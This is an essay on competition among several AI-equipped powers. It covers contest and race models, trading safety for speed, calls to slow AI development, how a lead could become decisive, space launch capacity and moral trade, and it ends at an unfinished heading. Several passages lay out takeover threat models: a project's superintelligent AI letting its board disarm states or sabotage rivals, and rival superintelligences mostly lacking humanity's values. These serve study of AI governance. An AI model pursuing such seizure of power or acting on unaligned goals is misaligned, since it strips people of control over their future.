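# Several AI-equipped powers in competition: moral trade, war and the waste of cosmic resources

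## The question and the ideas it needs

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence, a multipolar world is one in which several powers hold advanced AI and none of them can dictate to the rest. A power is a state, bloc or other organisation that controls such AI and that outsiders cannot overrule. Advanced AI means systems that do most intellectual work at least as well as people, including designing weapons and running a government. Philosophers and economists who study the very long term ask whether continued competition among such powers would raise or lower the value of the future. Rival powers might learn from one another and strike bargains across their moral differences. They might also fight, extort one another, or race for resources and use them up in the process.

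People who write on this subject do not share a standard of value. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) addresses this by allowing two readings of "the correct moral view". Someone who believes in objective moral facts can take the phrase literally, while a sceptic can take it to mean the preferences he would have after some ideal process of reflection. Either reader can then worry that the future will turn out badly by that standard.

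### Powers and singletons

The usual contrast to a multipolar world is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

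A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might tell its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it prescribes enough of their behaviour, world society then acts much like a single agent. Many independent groups can still pursue their own goals within a singleton, as they do within a liberal democracy. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

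A treaty could also create a singleton. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how two countries might bind themselves permanently. They would build an AI whose goal is to enforce the treaty, and each would verify that every military and police AI on both sides is loyal to it. This would require large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. A treaty covering weapons, territory and taxes would make the two countries a singleton without either conquering the other, while one covering a single class of weapon would leave them separate powers with one rule in common. The difference between several powers and one is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it is distinct from the difference between freedom and tyranny.

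### Linear and diminishing values

Many results about trade and conflict depend on how much a power wants more of what it already has. Values are linear when twice the resources achieve twice the good, without limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is exactly twice as good as 1,000. Values are diminishing when each further unit of resources adds less good than the one before. For example, if a power values its galaxies at the square root of their number, 100 galaxies are worth 10 to it, and it needs 400 to reach 20.

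Suppose each kind of power can choose between 40 galaxies for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. The power with linear values compares 40 with an average of 50 and gambles. The power with diminishing values compares the square root of 40, about 6.3, with half the square root of 100, which is 5, and takes the 40. If the gamble is a war and the certain option is a settlement, the first power may fight when the second would settle.

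The distinction also affects bargaining. A power that has nearly all it wants close to home will give up distant galaxies for little in return. Two powers with linear values and different uses for the same matter have less to offer each other. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* identifies this as a main obstacle to trade after superintelligence, since many groups may by then have satisfied all their wants that have diminishing returns.

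Linear values need not be altruistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who collect galaxies for their own sake or want ever more shrines to themselves. They use these cases against the argument that very rich people will end up spending nearly everything on doing good because selfish wants are satisfied quickly and altruistic ones slowly. They accept that most resources would go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, but those preferences may have nothing to do with altruism. Their present-day evidence is that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and give away around $50 billion a year, some 6 per cent of that income. Forethought grants that this is weak evidence, because nobody has yet been rich enough to run out of selfish things to buy.

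### Why the long run weighs so much

Part of the answer is the quantity of resources beyond Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* estimates that expanding into the solar system could provide about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and adds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. On the linear assumption that good grows in proportion to resources, nearly all the good that can ever exist depends on who gets those resources and what they do with them. For someone with diminishing values, remote galaxies matter much less and what happens on and near Earth matters more.

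The other part is that early arrangements may last. MacAskill argues that technology could remove the causes that made empires fall and creeds change, and that kept anyone in the year 1000 from steering the present. Rulers died, and they could not fix their successors' values or build institutions certain to carry out their wishes. With advanced AI, a state could train a system to uphold a constitution, give it the means of enforcement, keep copies in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check whether its successors had drifted. Digital minds need not age, and MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People who design new beings could also choose what those beings want.

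Foreign rivals would remain a source of upheaval unless defence became so much easier than attack that each power could hold its share indefinitely. In that case, a multipolar world could be as permanent as a singleton, and a bad early division of the cosmos might never be undone.

MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will occur. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of something other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This is one philosopher's judgement, and he assumes a reasonable chance that AI able to match human intellect will arrive within the lifetimes of people now living.

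MacAskill also argues for asking how good the future will be, as well as whether humanity will survive. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the century and that, if it survives, the future will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival then gains 20 per cent of a tenth, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Raising the future to the best feasible level, with the risk to survival unchanged, gains 80 per cent of nine tenths, or 72 per cent. The inputs are illustrative, though close to his own views. The calculation compares the size of the two problems but does not show that anyone can do much about the larger one, and he regards this as the strongest objection to his position.

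### Three ways competition can do harm

Imagine two powers, A and B, which hold 50 units of resources each.

In one case they race. Each uses up 30 units trying to get ahead, the efforts cancel out, and each finishes with 20. Economists call this a negative-sum outcome, meaning that everyone ends up worse off than under some other available arrangement. Arms races are the familiar example, and Bostrom points out that they waste resources even when no war follows. Both powers would sign an agreement to stop if each could trust the other to keep it, so the remedy is coordination, which requires inspection and credible commitments (promises or threats that others have reason to believe).

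In another case A threatens to destroy 30 of B's units unless B hands over 10, and B complies. A now has 60 and B has 40. Nothing has been wasted, so anyone who counted only the total would miss that A has deliberately made B worse off. A threat could also involve something worse than a loss of resources. Forethought warns that some groups might change their own values, or bind themselves, so as to produce things that others regard as bad. Better means of commitment do not help here in the way they help with a race, because a device that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. B needs a way to make threats unprofitable, or a rule against them that third parties will enforce.

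In the last case, B's values give it an advantage in competition, without any waste or threats. It puts no resources into leisure, helping the weak or reconsidering its decisions, and it grows until it holds 90 of the 100 units. B is content with this, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes the extreme version as "locusts", actors who value rapid expansion through space for its own sake. The remedy, if there is one, is to limit the competition itself or to keep such values from gaining power, but anyone who can impose that on an unwilling power is already some way towards being a singleton.

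This third outcome could happen without anyone intending it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that evolutionary forces could settle the course of the future even if nearly everyone held the same moral view and would have chosen differently. MacAskill also sees no reason why people who hold the correct moral view should be more likely to win by force.

Actual conflicts would combine these harms. A war might start with a threat, consume what both sides were fighting over, and leave the more ruthless side in charge. The harms are still worth distinguishing, because a treaty that prevents threats may not prevent the other two.

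### From Hanson to Forethought

The economist Robin Hanson raised an early version of the question in a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. By Bostrom's account, Hanson's model predicts that a race to colonise space will burn up the resources there unless a singleton prevents it. Bostrom had used the word "singleton" in informal remarks published in 2002, and his note of 2005 set out the case for and against. On the favourable side he listed four problems that a singleton might solve and a crowd of independent agencies might not:

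- arms races,
- the space race,
- extreme inequality after one party gains a decisive technological lead,
- evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere dreadful.

He also put forward the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thought it more likely true than not. His evidence was that political units have grown over time from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might extend this trend, while cryptography might hinder it. This is a thin basis for a forecast, because there is only one such history to extrapolate from and nobody has yet taken the step from large states to a single highest authority.

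Later writers asked the question about AI directly. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the AI systems themselves as the rivals and ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought then moved the discussion from coordination to moral value. *Better Futures* (August 2025) asks, among other things, whether people with different moral views could trade their way to a very good future, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord's work on moral trade. Two Forethought papers from 2026 take up related questions. *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build human-level AI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. *Moral public goods are a big deal* concerns things that many people want for moral reasons, such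 as less poverty in distant countries, although they want their own private goods more. *The value of moral diversity* (2026) asks how many people should share power if the aim is a near-best future.

### Plurality as a safeguard and as a trap

The case for several powers starts from the risk that any one of them may go wrong. Bostrom observes that if one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and the example of better-run neighbours may inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these corrections would operate. A good singleton might therefore keep a variety of societies within its borders, but its subjects would have to depend on it staying good.

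Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity is safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. They suppose that one in ten such systems has values aligned with humanity's. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. But if a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be friendly, and humanity can join coalitions with them, as small states do with large ones.

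The strength of this argument depends on the kind of values at stake. For someone with linear values, a certain tenth of the cosmos is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of all of it. On the square-root values described earlier, the certain tenth is worth about 32 per cent of the maximum and the gamble 10 per cent. Plurality therefore appeals to people who mainly want humanity to survive and live decently. People with linear values need a further reason to prefer it, such as gains from trade or better moral learning, and they must weigh that against whatever the rivals destroy. The argument also works only if the systems differ. If their makers train them all in much the same way, they may all share the same fault, and ten systems would then offer little more protection than one.

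The opposite intuition is that competition leaves no one free to choose. Each power arms and expands because the others do, and none can safely stop first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long, inconclusive wars among AI systems could kill humans as bystanders, and that a high enough risk of such wars might reverse their conclusion. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of several powers, also lists dangers: the spread of biological and cyber weapons to many actors, a constant risk that someone attempts a takeover, and societies stuck in bad equilibria that no member can leave on its own. Having more actors also raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy things, which would be fatal if a single actor could do enough damage. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single actor could.

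Forethought weighed some of these considerations and estimated that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million, each about as different from the others as two people picked at random. The estimate rests on guessed rates. If one person in 10,000 is strongly committed to the right values, the chance of finding at least one among *N* powerholders is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*. That is 63 per cent for ten thousand powerholders and 0.05 per cent for five. Forethought warns that the result is very sensitive to such inputs and leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, which would favour spreading power more widely.

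Powerholders, however, are individual people, and a power may contain one or a hundred million of them. Five rival dictatorships have five powerholders in total, while a world republic could have billions. Rivalry between states therefore does not guarantee the variety of moral views that Forethought's estimate depends on, and a singleton does not rule it out. Bostrom's corrections, such as emigration and the overtaking of a failed state, do require separate powers, but they would work even if those powers held much the same values.

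## The race for the lead, and whether it leaves several powers standing

The corrections that Bostrom expects neighbours to provide can happen only while several powers exist, and the race to build advanced AI may determine how many remain. A lead can bring customers and profits to a company, and wealth and military strength to a state. At the extreme, it becomes a decisive advantage, large enough for one power to impose its will on all others. To get ahead, rivals spend resources and accept dangers they would otherwise avoid.

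Most formal models of this race describe companies. A company that its government can overrule is not a power in the sense used here, but the incentives are similar enough for the models to be useful. The main difference is that a government could impose a common rule on its companies, while rival states have no authority above them to do so.

### How much of the prize the rivals use up

Economists use the word "contest" for situations in which, as Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, puts it, agents fight over property rights instead of trading them. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals want a prize worth *V*. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of everything the rivals spend, and the losers do not get their money back. If one rival spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, it can expect to gain

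*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*.

If each rival's chance of winning a prize worth *V* equals its share of total spending *X*, then a rival spending *x* raises its expected winnings by *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² with one more unit of spending. Each rival keeps spending until this gain falls to one unit. When *n* rivals are equal, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, which is half with two rivals and 80 per cent with five.

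Suppose two powers compete for a prize worth 100. Each spends 25, has an even chance of winning, and can expect a net gain of 25. If one cut its spending to 16, its chance would fall to 39 per cent and its expected net gain to 23. If it raised its spending to 36, its chance would rise to 59 per cent, but its expected net gain would again be about 23. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone, although each could expect 50 if neither spent anything. With five powers, each can expect a net gain of 4, whereas an equal division would give each 20.

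These results assume that each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. A more general version raises each rival's spending to some power, ε, before comparing the amounts. With *n* rivals, total spending is then ε(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, until it reaches the whole prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives that point as ε = *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.25 for five. When ε is high, a slight edge in effort nearly always wins. If AI is like that, two powers are enough to use up the whole prize. If luck matters a great deal and ε is one half, two powers use up only a quarter of it.

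The basic model also assumes that everyone spends at once, but real rivals watch one another. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that when contestants move in turn, a small number of them will spend almost as much as the prize is worth, though with only two the order makes no difference. A third assumption is that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds that when costs rise with the square of effort, the share of the prize's value that contestants spend grows in proportion to that value. A contest over control of the future could then waste nearly the full value of the prize or more, even though a contest over a modest market would waste little.

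The number of rivals can also change. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes a debate in which Richard Posner assumed free entry. As long as contestants together spend less than the prize is worth, newcomers expect a profit and keep joining until none is left. In Corchón's model, newcomers could work in ordinary production instead. If the prize is worth 100 and an outsider could earn 4 in ordinary production, five contestants enter and spend 80 between them, but if the outsider could earn only 1, ten enter and spend 90. Entry into advanced AI is expensive, which limits the number of contestants and, in this model, reduces the waste.

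Inequality between the powers also reduces their total spending. If one of two powers needs four times the resources to make the same progress, Corchón's formulas imply that the stronger power wins 80 per cent of the time and that the two together spend 32 units, where equals would spend 50. If two leaders are equal and a third power needs twice the resources they do, the third spends nothing. In the two-power case, the stronger power can expect a net gain of 64 from the contest, but only 50 from an equal division without one. It would therefore refuse an equal division, and any settlement would have to give it more than half.

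Finally, the contestants in Tullock's model produce nothing while they compete. According to Corchón, a planner concerned with welfare would stop contests of this kind, such as a fight for a monopoly, but might subsidise contests in research and development. AI spending belongs partly in the second group, because the chips and software that a power buys to get ahead can also do useful work. The fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* therefore measures how hard rivals compete, and it measures waste only to the extent that their efforts cancel out.

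### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can give up safety to go faster. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, set by chance between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

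A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At zero enmity the team does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would win one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the lower safety makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five, the same fractions as in Tullock's contest.

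Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with μ set to 2, which means luck in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
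| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the paper's model, more teams usually mean more danger, and less enmity always means less danger. An unexpected result is that the race is always safest when no team knows where it or its rivals stand. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

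The other results have exceptions. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the formulas give a 4.7 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

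In the model, the winner takes everything and teams choose only once, so no team can slow down in return for a rival's restraint. Later work shows that having only one round matters most for the result about information.

There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched people in pairs who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and tested whether they respond mainly to the level of risk, to their own taste for risk, or to their position in the race. It found that position mattered most, and that players chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a trailing team does not find the extra risk worth taking if everyone's capability is public and the leader is far enough ahead. The experiment suggests that real people are less ready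 to give up, though players in an idealised game stand to lose far less than a government does.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

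In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such appeals can fail when rivals are numerous or hostile, because a team may then gain by cutting corners even if all the others are careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about states. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. A state that pauses to improve safety becomes weaker relative to a rival that continues, and domination by that rival is a more immediate danger than badly designed AI. Every state therefore cuts safety to the lowest level it can tolerate.

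Fudenberg and Koh show that the conclusion changes when rivals can respond to each other. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own constant rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level that this knowledge can make safe. Once either firm's capability exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the size of the gap. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises.

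If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm can do better by changing course alone), and the firms can sustain a pattern in which the leader pauses and waits. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A firm holds back because it knows that if it rushes ahead, the other will follow and both will face the danger.

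Suppose that profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced at full speed, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Keeping pace with safety then lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if racing carries a risk equivalent to a steady 5 per cent a year or more. This condition compares only the two joint outcomes, and each firm must still resist the temptation to move first. Faster progress in safety helps, but even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI possibly could, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk.

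Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the moment a firm builds a capability and the moment its rival can see it. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build in secret, and the harder it is to sustain restraint. Information about rivals therefore helps sustain restraint here, the opposite of its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. The two models are compatible. In *Racing to the Precipice*, rivals choose once and cannot react, so knowing that a competitor is close only creates pressure. When rivals can react, that knowledge also lets each one punish the other for abandoning restraint. The second model seems closer to reality for a race that lasts for years, except near the end, when there may be no time left to react.

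*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each value winning safely at 1 and losing safely at 1 − *W*, so *W* measures how much better it is to win. Armstrong and colleagues call this quantity enmity. A state that races cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.85 and gains an advantage equal to 0.15 divided by a measure of how uncertain the technology is. States therefore have little to gain from racing if *W* is small or the technology is very uncertain. If the winner would obtain a decisive advantage and use it, *W* is close to 1, and the case for restraint has to rest on the danger alone.

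### How much restraint is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the same problem. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate, but each company has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the group. First, it bears only a third of the expected losses that its extra speed creates for the industry. Second, arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize at the others' expense.

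Gan combines these effects by calculating how much the danger would have to fall before a company accepted another month's delay. Under a common rule, the three companies would accept the delay if it lowered their cumulative risk by 0.25 per cent, which just offsets the loss from waiting. A company acting alone would require 0.75 per cent because the danger is shared, and 8.3 per cent once the contest for the prize is included.

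| Three companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Acting separately, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, the others respond | – | 57% |

Removing the prize for speed achieves most of what the common rule does, while a single company that restrains itself achieves about a quarter of it. Its rivals cut the share of their computing power that they put into research from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, but they continue to race each other. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies and 81 per cent with four, so here too the danger grows with the number of rivals.

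Gan's inputs are judgements. He takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the speed he assumed. If he sets the racing risk at 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the contest explains less of the difference. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, the calibration fails, because each month of slow progress is so dangerous in itself that delay may not be worthwhile. The ordering of the cases is therefore more believable than the percentages.

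Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties for breaking it and no cap on how fast companies may go. Gan's model implies that signing it would leave the race as fast as before, since arriving early would still pay just as well. Better safety work would lower the risk, but the companies would respond by speeding up. If each company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 per cent. The section on agreements covers what rival states might sign and how they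 would enforce it.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Whether several powers survive the race depends on how a lead changes over time. Suppose two powers grow at the same rate and one is six months behind. If capabilities double every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as strong as the follower. If they double every month, the leader is always 64 times as strong. The leader pulls further ahead if each improvement makes the next one easier, and the follower catches up if improvements become harder to find.

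AI research could speed up in this way because AI systems can do part of it. In Gan's calibration, capability reaches the halfway point after about 15 of the 18 months and covers the second half in three. A rival following the same path three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. But in the same calibration, four times as much computing power only doubles the pace of research, so a power cannot turn a large advantage in chips into an equally large advantage in speed. Training AI systems and building power stations and chip factories also take months or years, which limits how many rounds of improvement a leader can complete before others catch up.

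In January 2026 Forethought argued that the first project to build human-level AI might become a world government without anyone intending it. The project has to decide whom its systems should obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If those systems then rapidly improve themselves to superintelligence, the board controls something far more powerful than any rival. The board might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed, sabotage competing projects, or seize the resources of space and shut others out. It could also hand power back, but that would be the project's own decision.

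Forethought calls the scenario speculative and the note work in progress. It reasons that a project is more likely to end up ruling the world the faster its AI improves, the longer the improvement lasts and the less that improvement depends on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, since its government has more force and can take it over. A single government's project can't be taken over in this way, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts essential for making chips unless they receive the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure because it would have more force, fewer potential enemies and possibly the whole chip supply chain within its borders.

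The leading project needs time to turn superior intelligence into control, and it has to finish before the next project reaches the same level. Gaining influence through elections takes years, and cornering a market takes a great deal of money and time. Sabotaging a rival's computers could be much faster, so the outcome depends heavily on whether attack or defence is stronger in cyber security at the time.

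### What could keep several powers in the race

Gan considers an extreme case of knowledge spreading, in which every company publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so the contest disappears, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that in practice companies publish late, keep some findings private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. Imitation across borders keeps powers close together, but one country's companies cannot safely slow down if a foreign competitor uses what they publish. Theft has a similar effect. Forethought lists stealing model weights among the drastic steps that excluded countries might take, along with cutting corners on safety and striking the leader's facilities (discussed in the section on war).

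A stolen or published model puts its new owner on equal terms with the developer only if the new owner has the computers to run it. James Tillman argues in a November 2026 piece for Forethought that this requirement is getting harder to meet. Earlier reasoning models did no better when they thought about a task for longer than they ever had in training, but some newer ones keep improving when users give them far more computing power per task than they had in training. Two powers with identical models could then get very different results, and the one with more computing power could concentrate it on a few decisive problems, such as finding more efficient ways to train AI.

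Weaker powers can also combine against the leader. Suppose the leader holds 40 per cent of the world's capabilities and three others hold 20 per cent each. The leader can defeat any one of them but not all three together. Such a coalition can keep a balance for a long time, because each member knows that it would be next if another fell. It fails if the leader already holds more than half, passes half before the others have agreed to act, or wins over one member with a good offer. When growth is fast, the main danger is that the leader passes half before the others agree, since governments may need longer to form an alliance than the leader needs to double its strength.

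Some weaker powers can also resist through their role in making chips. A country that makes an essential component can demand access to the leader's AI in exchange, even if its military is weak. But it has a reason to bargain early, because its leverage lasts only until the leader can make the component itself, and the leader would use a superior AI to make difficult things like this early on.

Each of these forces works better when the race is close. A power that has no hope of winning may therefore still race, because staying close behind prevents the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. The models of Tullock and of Armstrong and colleagues leave out this incentive. Such a power helps keep several powers standing, but it also adds to the spending and to the pressure to neglect safety. Defence involves the same tension, because good protection against a rogue AI also protects badly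 governed rivals from a well-intentioned leader. Measures that make AI safer in this respect therefore tend to leave more powers standing.

The case that several powers will last is strongest if AI improves over years, several projects stay within months of one another, and larger size stops bringing proportionate gains. It is weakest if one project starts improving very rapidly with nobody close behind. There is no direct evidence about the returns to AI that improves itself beyond human level, and present trends come from research that people and existing institutions still slow down. A forecast of either outcome should therefore be tentative.

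### Launch capacity and the solar system

A balance of power on Earth might not last. The Sun's energy and the asteroids' material so far exceed Earth's resources that a power which controlled them could overtake all the others. Expansion to other stars would come next, and the great distances there might make settled territory hard to conquer. A single power could therefore gain control during the development of AI, the industrialisation of the solar system, or expansion beyond it. The earlier stages matter more, because a power that controlled the solar system could stop others from leaving it.

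The most concrete version of this concern is that one country could control launches into space. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could use this lead to lock rivals out of space, perhaps using the space-based interceptors planned for its Golden Dome missile defence. Rivals might fight back by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to lock rivals out but refrain from using it.

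The two also discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China moving ahead on Earth during a rapid industrial expansion. A power that arrives early could occupy scarce orbital positions, learn from more attempts, and start building with material found in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Growth compounds in space too. If industry there doubles every year, a power that starts five years late would need 32 times its rival's initial investment to draw level.

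A large share of launches is not yet a decisive advantage, because rockets can be copied, launch sites are exposed, and a country with nuclear weapons can make it more dangerous to shut it out. According to the podcast, the lead could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even without a space race. If one country did exclude the others from space, it would be hard to say whether several powers were left. Several states might remain secure on Earth for centuries, each too well defended to invade, while one of them controlled nearly everything else. That division might be acceptable to someone whose values have diminishing returns to resources, but for someone with linear values it would be close to a singleton.

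### What gaps between today's models can tell

Test scores are the easiest way to measure how far one country's or company's models trail another's, but they cover released models, and companies may have stronger ones that nobody outside has seen. Two companies with equal products could be months apart in private. A small gap in scores is therefore weaker evidence than it is often taken to be that several powers will stay in the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this delay in seeing a rival's progress also makes restraint difficult.

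Tillman's observation adds a second difficulty. If a model improves with far more computing power than a standard test allows, its score is a poor guide to the best work its owner could get from it. He expects such models to make it harder for evaluators to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anyone trying to measure a rival has the same problem, because the gap that matters is between the most each side can do when it uses all its chips to work on an important problem, and neither side publishes that.

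A lead of the same length can matter more as AI improves. While people do most of the research, a follower six months behind loses some sales and can copy what the leader has released. Once AI systems do most of the research, those six months could contain most of the progress that matters, as in Gan's calibration, where the last three months cover half the distance. Test scores also don't measure who controls the chip factories, the power supply or the launch sites, so a power could match the leader on every test and still be unable to build the industry that turns a good model into an army or a fleet of spacecraft.

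## How trade between moral views creates gains

If several powers survive the race for advanced AI, they will have different values, and each will hold resources the others could use. Moral disagreement often causes conflict, but it also allows bargains that people who agreed about everything would have no reason to make. Ord (2015) introduced this idea in *Moral Trade* and compared such bargains with ordinary commerce.

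### Ord's examples and definition

In one of Ord's examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that help the world's poor. Paul does not think animals matter morally and eats meat mostly for convenience. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and, in return, she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. By changing his diet, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

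Trade is possible even between direct opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If they each give to Oxfam instead, which they both support, neither side of the gun debate gains an advantage and Oxfam receives $2,000.

This deal can work despite some disagreement about facts. Suppose each donor thinks that campaigners on their own side are twice as effective as those on the other. Each then sees the two donations together as worth $500 to their cause, and should still accept the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the cause. The savings come from the same source as in Tullock's contest, where rivals spend money to offset each other's spending, but here the donors also have a shared purpose to spend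 the savings on.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its pure form, each side thinks the result is morally better. He also counts mixed cases, such as one person paying another to stop eating meat, where one side gains morally and the other gains money. But he calls it ordinary trade if the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign. Both may think the world is better for it, but they would have made the same swap if their moral views had been identical.

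In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc distinguishes moral trade from ordinary trade differently. People who trade ordinary goods benefit from having different tastes. If you like blueberries and I like raspberries, we can both eat more of what we like. In moral trade, each side wants the other to behave differently and would be happiest if the other shared its view. By this test, a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep a holy day are making an ordinary trade, because neither minds what the other does on those days. Pelc concludes that moral trade reduces the harm from disagreement but gives nobody a reason to want more disagreement. The gains from trade are therefore a reason to worry less about a world of morally different powers, but they do not by themselves make that world better than one that agrees on the right values.

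### Dividing the galaxies

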